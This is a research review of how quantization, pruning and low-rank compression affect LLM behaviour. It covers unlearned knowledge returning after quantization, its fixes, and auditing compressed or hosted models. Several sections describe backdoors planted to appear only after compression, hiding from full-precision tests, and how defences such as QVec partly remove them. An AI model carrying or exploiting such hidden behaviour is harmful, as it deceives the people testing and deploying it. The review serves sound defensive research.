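Unlearning is extra training that makes a model forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a model is quantized after unlearning in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). They used two unlearning methods: gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats that text as a rejected answer. To protect the model's other knowledge, they combined each method with training on text the model should keep, or with training that holds its predictions on that text close to the original model's.

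In one experiment, the goal was to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from the models but keep knowledge from a fan encyclopedia. The verbatim score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the novel, and the kept-knowledge score measures how well it answers questions about the encyclopedia. The retrained model's training data did not include the novels.

| Model | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 8-bit | Verbatim, 4-bit | Kept knowledge, full precision | Kept knowledge, 4-bit |
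| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions held close | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO, training on kept text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, predictions held close | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

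Models trained to forget unwanted knowledge, using methods that protect their other knowledge, retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. At 8 bits they behaved much as they did at full precision. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ were no better than round-to-nearest at keeping the unwanted knowledge from returning.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a smaller rise in retention, from 13% to 54%, for a set of BBC news articles. Those figures match the unlearned models' verbatim scores divided by the full-precision original model's score. But quantization also reduces the original model's recall of the articles, and the 4-bit unlearned models retained about 92% as much as the 4-bit original.

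The scores on knowledge the models were meant to keep are a further sign that quantization largely undid the unlearning. Unlearning had lowered these scores, and quantization raised them in three of the four models, although it normally lowers such scores. All four models ended up close to 50.5, the score of the original model quantized to 4 bits.

### Why the forgetting disappears

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0003 for ordinary training, because larger changes would damage the model. If weights are spread evenly within a rounding step of size *s*, moving a weight by a smaller amount *d* has a *d*/*s* chance of changing its rounded value. With a 4-bit step of 0.093, a change of 0.001 alters the rounded value of about 1% of weights, compared with about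 18% for an 8-bit step of 0.0055. *QUAIL* (2026) makes a similar argument.

This is probably not the whole explanation, because the 1% of weights that do change move by a full step, 93 times as far as unlearning moved them. The average movement over many weights is therefore about the same as before rounding. By the first-order estimate, much of the forgetting should survive rounding.

Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the forgetting is easily disrupted. They moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions and found that its performance changed much more sharply on the forgotten text than on the kept text. Rounding error is far larger than the unlearning update, so it may push the model out of the narrow region in which it forgets. Adding random noise as large as the rounding error could help separate the explanations. If the noise also made the model recall the novels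 again, the small size of the unlearning update could not be the only cause.

### Replies and fixes

The knowledge does not always return. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) used the same two benchmarks and forgetting methods, but its unlearned models hardly ever reproduced more text at 4 bits. Some had forgotten little before quantization. On the news articles, one scored 49.0 for verbatim text, against the original model's 56.9. But two models that had stopped reproducing the novels altogether still scored 0 at 4 bits, so whether the knowledge returns depends on how the developer carries out the unlearning.

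Whether quantization restores unlearned knowledge also depends on what the model has to forget. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), the score on questions about the novels after unlearning with NPO rose from 2.1 to 30.3 at 4 bits. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy after NPO was 28% at every precision, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A 14-billion-parameter model also showed no rise on WMDP. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of hazardous knowledge with another unlearning method. These results are encouraging for safety, although a model can fail a multiple-choice test and still reveal something useful in a free-text answer.

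*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) points out that quantization can reduce a model's overlap with a reference text just by making it write worse. A lower score at 4 bits therefore does not necessarily mean better forgetting, and a fair test also needs a score for kept knowledge. With a method called RMU, for example, the score on the novels fell from 24.4 to 8.2 at 4 bits, but the kept-knowledge score also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8.

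Developers can make forgetting survive quantization, though usually with drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, uses a higher learning rate but changes only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. Wang and colleagues' method updates only the layers most important for forgetting. It also rounds the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding. The table compares 4-bit models on questions about the news articles.

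| 4-bit model | Articles to forget | Articles to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions held close | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same with SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same with Wang and colleagues' method | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Both fixes brought the forgetting to about the level of the retrained model, but both also removed knowledge that the retrained model kept. In one model trained to forget the novels, SURE also cut TruthfulQA accuracy from 35.1% to 0.2% at full precision. That is far below chance, so a loss of facts alone can't explain it.

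Abitante and colleagues instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added weights at a higher learning rate, then merge the two sets before quantizing. In their best case, the 4-bit model scored 0 on questions about the novels and kept more of its other knowledge than the ordinary unlearned version (50.3 against 44.1). *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that unlearned knowledge partly returned with another method. The model's score on the news articles rose by 9.4 points at 4 bits, to 28.8, but stayed below the 35.4 of a retrained 4-bit model.

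Refusal usually survives 4-bit quantization better than unlearning does. But developers sometimes correct a refusal problem with a small update late in training, and quantization could undo that correction in the same way. They should therefore test the correction again in the quantized model.

### Deliberate demonstrations

Someone who controls a model's training can also deliberately make it behave differently after compression. In 2021, researchers demonstrated image classifiers that looked normal at full precision and misbehaved once compressed. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that quantization can have the same effect in language models, and extended this work in 2025. Another 2025 demonstration used pruning. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) added low-rank approximation, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one.

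Sending more test prompts to the full-precision model does not solve this problem, because the behaviour is almost absent before quantization. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model built to insert planted content into its replies. It did so in 0.07% of replies at full precision and in 92.9% after 8-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits preserved the forgetting in Zhang and colleagues' models, but it did not protect against this deliberate attack.

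### Testing the build and checking its source

The most direct defence is to test the exact model file that will be deployed, in the software that will run it. A handful of ordinary prompts would expose a behaviour that appears in 93% of replies, if the tester looks for that kind of behaviour. Testing only harmful requests could miss insecure code or planted content.

Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If it appears on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 500 prompts has only a 39% chance of revealing it. In Evans and Tanner's experiments, the behaviour also needed a particular trigger in the input, which an ordinary test set would be unlikely to contain.

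Users can also use a checksum or digital signature to confirm that a file is the one the developer published, though this does not show that the model will behave well after compression. If the quantizer always gives the same output for the same input, a user can quantize the verified original and compare the result with a build offered for download. The quantizing software must also be trustworthy. Yang and colleagues cite two attacks from 2026 that tamper with the software instead of the model, and say that their defence does not cover them.

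### Removing hidden behaviour

Yang and colleagues' defence, QVec, starts by quantizing the model once to find the rounding error. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

corrected weights = *W* − α × (quantized *W* − *W*)

Suppose the step is 0.1 and α is 0.5. A weight of 0.14 would round to 0.1, an error of −0.04, so QVec raises it to 0.16, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.12 rises only to 0.13 and still rounds to 0.1. If weights are spread evenly within each step, the share that rounds to a different value is α/(1 + α), or one third in this example. Changing how these weights round can break up a pattern of errors that someone has arranged, but it also moves the weights further from their original values, which can reduce the model's general ability.

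Yang and colleagues compared QVec against adding random noise before quantization. They tested two planted behaviours in Gemma-2B and one in StarCoder-1B, a code-writing model. In the table, lower is better for the two Gemma-2B behaviours and higher is better for secure code.

| Behaviour measured (%) | Format | Full precision | Quantized, no defence | With noise | With QVec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
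| Planted content | 8-bit | 0.07 | 92.9 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| Planted content | NF4 | 0.07 | 89.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Unwarranted refusals | 8-bit | 1.6 | 25.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Unwarranted refusals | FP4 | 2.4 | 60.7 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Secure code | 8-bit | 49.0 | 2.7 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| Secure code | NF4 | 79.7 | 4.7 | 63.9 | 88.8 |

QVec removed most of the planted behaviour in every case, but simple noise worked better against unwarranted refusals in FP4, a 4-bit format. General ability sometimes fell. For example, in the NF4 model with planted content, the MMLU score fell from 38.9% to 31.9% with QVec and to 30.7% with noise.

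Results on image classifiers were also uneven at 4 bits. Two earlier defences, EFRAP and LAC, change the quantization process. For one attack on a small classifier, the success rate was about 5% with these defences and 9–18% with QVec. On a harder set of images, it was 37–39% with EFRAP and LAC and 2–13% with QVec. The ranges for QVec come from two settings for how much accuracy the user is willing to lose.

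These figures may overstate how well QVec would work in practice. Its procedure chooses the α that leaves the least misbehaviour, among those that preserve accuracy. A defender who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't measure it, and would have to choose α some other way.

### When compression can change an answer

Evans and Tanner worked out how large a weight change has to be before it can alter an output. Their general result is that a change can make a classifier's correct answer wrong only if

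margin ≤ √2 × *L* × size of the change

Here *L* is the most the classifier's scores can move per unit of change in the weights, and the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. The answer cannot change if the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, but it may change if the right-hand side is larger.

The guarantee was tested on one image and one classifier, with a margin of 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights gave a right-hand side of 1.61, which is below the margin, so the guarantee applied. Pruning 11% gave 5.40, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the answer did not change until 17% of the weights were pruned. Even the 10% figure depends on an estimate of *L* measured at particular weights, and a strict guarantee needs a value that holds throughout the range of possible changes.

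The bound must allow for the worst possible pattern of errors, whereas errors from ordinary rounding mostly cancel. In the first-order estimate, the worst pattern across *n* weights moves the margin √*n* times as far as a typical random pattern of the same size, or about 89,000 times as far for 8 billion weights. An attacker may not get anywhere near this limit, but the gap makes experience with accidental rounding errors a poor guide to deliberate ones. It also makes the bound too loose to certify many answers in a large language model.

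For language models, Evans and Tanner use a local approximation, which they describe as a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate. They estimated that low-rank compression of Phi-2 from 2,560 dimensions to about 1,900 would not change its answers on their samples. The more cautious bound put the limit at about 2,100. Both methods work one input at a time, so neither can rule out hidden behaviour on inputs the tester has not thought of.

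### Trusted and unknown sources

If the weights come from a trusted developer, nobody has designed them to exploit rounding, so full-precision tests are useful evidence about the compressed model, especially at 8 bits. Extra tests of the compressed model can focus on narrow refusals and on anything the developer added or removed with a small, late update. Evans and Tanner's estimates could help identify which answers compression is most likely to change.

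If a model's source is unknown, good results at full precision are almost no evidence of how the compressed copy will behave, even at 8 bits. Testing the copy can reveal common misbehaviour, but a clean result does not rule out rare or triggered behaviour. Methods for removing such behaviour reduce the risk without eliminating it. It is safer to start from a known developer's verified original and quantize it with trusted software. A stranger's build of a well-known model should be treated as coming from an unknown source unless the user can reproduce it from the developer's weights.

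## What is tested when compressed models are released and served

A compressed model from a trustworthy source has not necessarily been well tested. Some developers now release their own models in a low-bit format, and companies such as Red Hat publish compressed copies of other developers' models. Hosting companies may compress the models they serve, volunteers upload compressed files for others to download, and users can compress models themselves. Any of them could test refusal, truthfulness and calibration, but most of the test results they publish concern general ability.

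### Published claims that nothing was lost

In August 2026, Singh audited 17 published statements that a compressed model performed as well as its original, or negligibly worse. Seven came from papers on compression methods, including GPTQ, AWQ, Wanda and SparseGPT. Another seven came from model cards (the documents that accompany released models) and a developer's blog, and three from makers of serving software. Singh excluded one model card because the sentence attributed to it had been put together from a table cell, which left 16.

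None of the 16 stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Ten claimed equivalence only in words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was a measured result, such as the percentage of the original's score that the compressed model kept. A measured loss of 0.3 points, for example, can't serve as a tolerance, because a tolerance has to be set before seeing the data. Singh made the same mistake in an earlier version of the audit, which used each source's largest reported difference as that source's tolerance and found that four claims rested on too few test items. With a uniform tolerance of 2 points, only one did.

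None of the 16 provided item-level results for the tasks behind its claim. Three Red Hat model cards came closest, with item-level results for other tests. Without item-level results for the tasks behind a claim, outsiders can't calculate churn or run a paired test. Singh estimates that a file of such results for a benchmark of a few thousand items would be only a few megabytes.

In the audit, Singh judges the evidence for the claims, does not call any of them false, and thinks several are very probably correct. Five claims could not be assessed. Four lacked essential information, such as a sample size or a baseline. The fifth, from the AWQ paper, concerned image captions, which receive graded scores instead of being marked right or wrong.

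Ten of the other 11 used enough test items for a tolerance of 2 points, even if churn was fairly high. The GPTQ paper used 1,838 questions, fewer than the estimated 2,010 required. A true 80% chance of passing requires larger samples. The ten still have enough items for that, but the GPTQ paper falls slightly short even if churn was fairly low. All these requirements are rough because no source reported its churn, so Singh had to estimate it from other builds, which were 4-bit quantized models in the case of the two pruning papers.

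Missing information was therefore a more common problem than small tests. Claims about refusal would probably have both problems, because AdvBench, which tests refusal, is far smaller than MMLU.

Publishing item-level results for refusal also risks spreading harmful text. Kaya avoided this by releasing the analysis code and every judge and human label, each with its prompt number, and sharing the replies only with researchers who request them. Anyone can recompute the churn from these labels, but checking whether the labels are right requires the replies.

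### Models trained in the format they ship in

Developers can bring the tested model closer to the shipped one by training with rounding in place and then testing the rounded version. Quantization-aware training keeps a precise copy of each weight but uses the rounded value to produce the model's output. For example, if the stored weight is 0.29 and the nearest allowed values are 0.233 and 0.327, the model uses 0.327. If training pushes the stored weight below 0.28, the model switches to 0.233. Training therefore responds to the rounded model's behaviour, including any refusals that rounding has weakened.

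Several recent open mixture-of-experts models use this approach. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few for each token. Most of the weights are in the experts, so developers concentrate on compressing those.

OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models with the expert weights in MXFP4. The project description, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, states that all evaluations used the same format. The safety tests in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cover disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias, but the card has no section on calibration. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* lists scores for eight categories of disallowed content, where 1 means that the model never complied. The scores range from 0.967 to 1 for the larger model and from 0.947 to 1 for the smaller one. They apply to the 4-bit weights that people download, so there is no need to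 extrapolate from 16-bit results.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did much the same with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering. According to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, quantization often damages such models substantially because their replies are so long. Moonshot therefore trained the experts for 4-bit use during post-training and reported all benchmark results at 4 bits. Its 2026 model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. The model card, *Kimi K3*, describes MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, both with quantization-aware training starting at supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example replies.

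DeepSeek released the base versions of its V4 models mostly in FP8 and the chat versions with their experts in a 4-bit format, which it also used in training. The method is spreading to open tools too. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes a pipeline for reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using scores for its own replies. The pipeline simulates 4-bit rounding during training and generates the replies with real 4-bit weights. LMSYS reports that, compared with 16-bit training, the process was about as stable and the model being trained matched the one generating replies about as closely.

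When a model is trained at low precision, any test of the finished model applies to the released weights, but the developer's tests may not cover refusal or calibration. Kimi K3's model card lists 45 benchmarks of reasoning, coding, office work and vision, none of which measures either.

The same weights can behave differently on different servers. DeepSeek wrote its low-level software so that training and serving give identical results, regardless of which other requests the server is processing. Moonshot AI said in its 2026 announcement of Kimi K3 that it was working with hosting partners to agree on technical details before releasing the weights.

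One such detail is how the server handles earlier messages. The gpt-oss models are designed for servers that remove their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, while Kimi K3 requires the server to send its reasoning back unchanged. A host that treated both the same way would run one of them differently from how its developer intended. A safety test that uses only single-turn requests would not reveal this, because those requests contain no earlier reasoning.

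Released weights also lack protections found in a developer's own service. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that some users will need to add safeguards to match those in its products, and says that other organisations will decide for themselves how to keep their systems safe.

### Compressing a 4-bit model again

Other people still convert these models, often to make them run faster on particular hardware. The converted model may use no fewer bits than the original, but its weights differ. Suppose someone converts a group of MXFP4 weights, whose largest value is 6 before scaling, to a format with seven equal steps between 0 and 6. Each step is about 0.857, so 0.5 and 1 both become 0.857, while 1.5 and 2 both become 1.714. Training prepared the model for the rounding errors of MXFP4, but not for those added by the conversion.

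VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* is a conversion of this kind. VESSL, which did not develop Kimi K3, changed the model's expert weights from MXFP4 to evenly spaced 4-bit values, with one scale for every 128 weights instead of every 32. The new build produced text 17.9% faster. VESSL compared the build's scores on four tests with the original's published scores. The last column below gives a 90% interval calculated from VESSL's error estimates.

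| Test | Items | VESSL's build (%) | Original, published (%) | Difference (points) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 92.9 | 93.5 | −0.6 | −3.6 to +2.4 |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 1,730 | 80.3 | 81.6 | −1.3 | −2.9 to +0.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 100 | 82.0 | 74.7 | +7.3 | +1.0 to +13.6 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 288 | 56.9 | 58.7 | −1.8 | −6.6 to +3.0 |

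All four differences are within two standard errors, as VESSL notes, but this does not establish equivalence because none of the intervals fits within a tolerance of 2 points. The intervals would be even wider if they included chance variation in the published scores.

VESSL also warns that its test set-up differed from the one behind the published scores, and that the apparent gain on AA-LCR should not count as an improvement. Such differences can affect results. In Singh's tests of an unchanged model with 1.5 billion weights, each of five changes to the test settings altered 0.8 to 1.6 times as many answers as quantization did.

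VESSL could have compared the behavior of the original and compressed models, because it ran both on the same hardware to measure their speed, but it reported no test of refusal, truthfulness or calibration. Its suggested server settings store the attention cache in FP8 with the E4M3 encoding, which flipped 7.1% of refusals in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody has shown that Kimi K3 is similarly sensitive, but the published tests of the original model can't rule it out.

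An individual's upload, *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, used a better comparison but a narrower test. The official Kimi K2.6 has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and the copy uses 4 bits for both. The uploader gave both versions the same MMLU prompts, and accuracy fell from 89.62% to 89.05%, a net loss of about 80 correct answers. If the share of answers that changed between right and wrong matched the 4.8% median that Singh found in newer builds, about 670 answers would have changed.

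The uploader also ran MMLU without the chat template. This is reasonable for comparing knowledge, but it provides very little evidence about refusal in a chat service, which uses the template.

### Checking a hosted model

Someone who uses a model through a hosting company usually can't inspect its weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that hosts have an incentive to substitute smaller or quantized versions, because large models are expensive to run and customers want fast replies.

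The standard check compares replies from the host with replies from a reference copy whose weights the auditor trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests statistically whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. Its public dataset has a million replies from five models, including quantized versions. A third of the hosted Llama models in that audit deviated from the reference weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

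Different software or a different template could also change the replies, so a deviation does not prove that the host quantized the model. It does not show that refusal got worse either. Kaya's 8-bit builds reproduced at most 35% of the original replies word for word, but their rates of harmful replies did not change detectably.

The rank-based test needs only one reply from the host per prompt. The auditor generates many replies from the reference model, scores every reply and finds where the host's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly, so about 10% of the host's replies should fall in the top tenth. If far more do, the models probably differ.

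*One Token Is Enough* makes each query cheaper still by asking for a one-token answer, such as a random number. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and the answers they choose too often differ from model to model. Suppose the reference model gives 7 in 60% of its answers and the hosted one in 52%. With 1,000 answers from each, the difference is about 3.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with services that don't reveal probabilities.

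These tests can show that a hosted model differs from the reference, but passing them does not prove that the two are the same. A small test might miss a change, and a model could refuse less often even if the numbers it picks most often stay the same. A host could also send only part of its traffic to a copy that is cheaper to run. If it sent 20% to a copy that fulfilled 10 more of every 100 harmful requests, the overall rate would rise by only 2 percentage points, which could take thousands of prompts to detect.

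An auditor interested in refusal therefore has to send harmful requests to the service itself. The result then covers the whole service, including any safeguards outside the model, so it can't be used to judge the weights alone. Moonshot's notes on Kimi K3, for example, include results from 80 coding tasks, some related to security. Claude Fable 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused one task, and another 13 triggered a fallback.

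### Cheaper ways to test a build

Cost is one reason to skip safety tests, so a quick way to pick out the risky builds would help. Kadadekar's score based on refusal wording, called the Refusal Template Stability Index, flagged all ten risky builds, which had lost refusals but kept most of their quality. Simpler signals that left about as many builds in the low-risk group did somewhat worse:

| Signal | Risky builds flagged, out of 10 |
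| --- | --- |
| Full index | 10 |
| Change in the number of different refusal openings | 9 |
| Change in refusal rate | 8 |
| Change in the share of the most common opening | 7 |
| Change in how evenly the openings are spread | 6 |

Kadadekar fitted the index to these same 45 compressed builds. As a partial check, Kadadekar left out one build at a time, refitted the index on the rest and scored the one left out. The index still flagged all ten builds it was meant to detect. But Kadadekar chose the signals and the cut-off using the full set, and builds of the same model are not independent. Even if they were, detecting ten out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 72%. Kadadekar says the index needs refitting before anyone uses it on other models or software.

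All ten builds were classed as risky partly because their refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points, so a rule that flagged every such fall would catch all ten by definition. The refusal-rate result of eight must therefore reflect a different measure or cut-off, and it is not good evidence that wording identifies risky builds better than refusal rates do.

The index also saves less work than it seems to. Measuring refusal wording requires sending harmful requests to both the original and the compressed model and collecting the replies. That is most of the work of a direct comparison, which only adds labeling the replies.

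KL divergence can be measured without harmful requests, and it tracked flips closely across Dutta and colleagues' builds. But it seems less useful for comparing builds that perform almost as well as the original, which are the ones developers most need help choosing among. Singh cites a 2026 study by Nikolić and colleagues in which measures based on KL divergence no longer ranked such builds reliably.

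A tester can run a paired test in stages. With 100 harmful requests and churn of 18%, the standard error of the net shift is about 4 points. That is small enough to detect a loss as large as the 68 points Kadadekar measured by keyword count in one build, but not to rule out a loss of 5. If a build passes, the tester can move on to the 617 requests needed to test for equivalence within 5 points. The tester should also add harmless requests to detect over-refusal, and have people label some of the replies, including some for which the judge's verdict did not change.

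This test takes little computing for small models. Kaya's experiments took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. They had 207 steps, each of which involved building a model, generating replies or judging them, so the average step took about half an hour. At that rate, making one build, running it and its original, and judging both sets of replies would take about two and a half hours. Kimi K3 requires far more hardware, and VESSL's build needs 16 data-centre processors. But VESSL had already run 2,316 test items on it, so adding 617 harmful requests would have increased the number of items by only about a quarter.

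Developers could make testing easier for others by publishing the original model's label for each prompt, along with the exact prompts, template and settings. Anyone who compressed the model could then run only the compressed version and compare its labels with the original's, prompt by prompt. They would need to use the same software and judge, or repeat part of the original run as a check. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a software change for an effect of compression, as may have happened with Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds.
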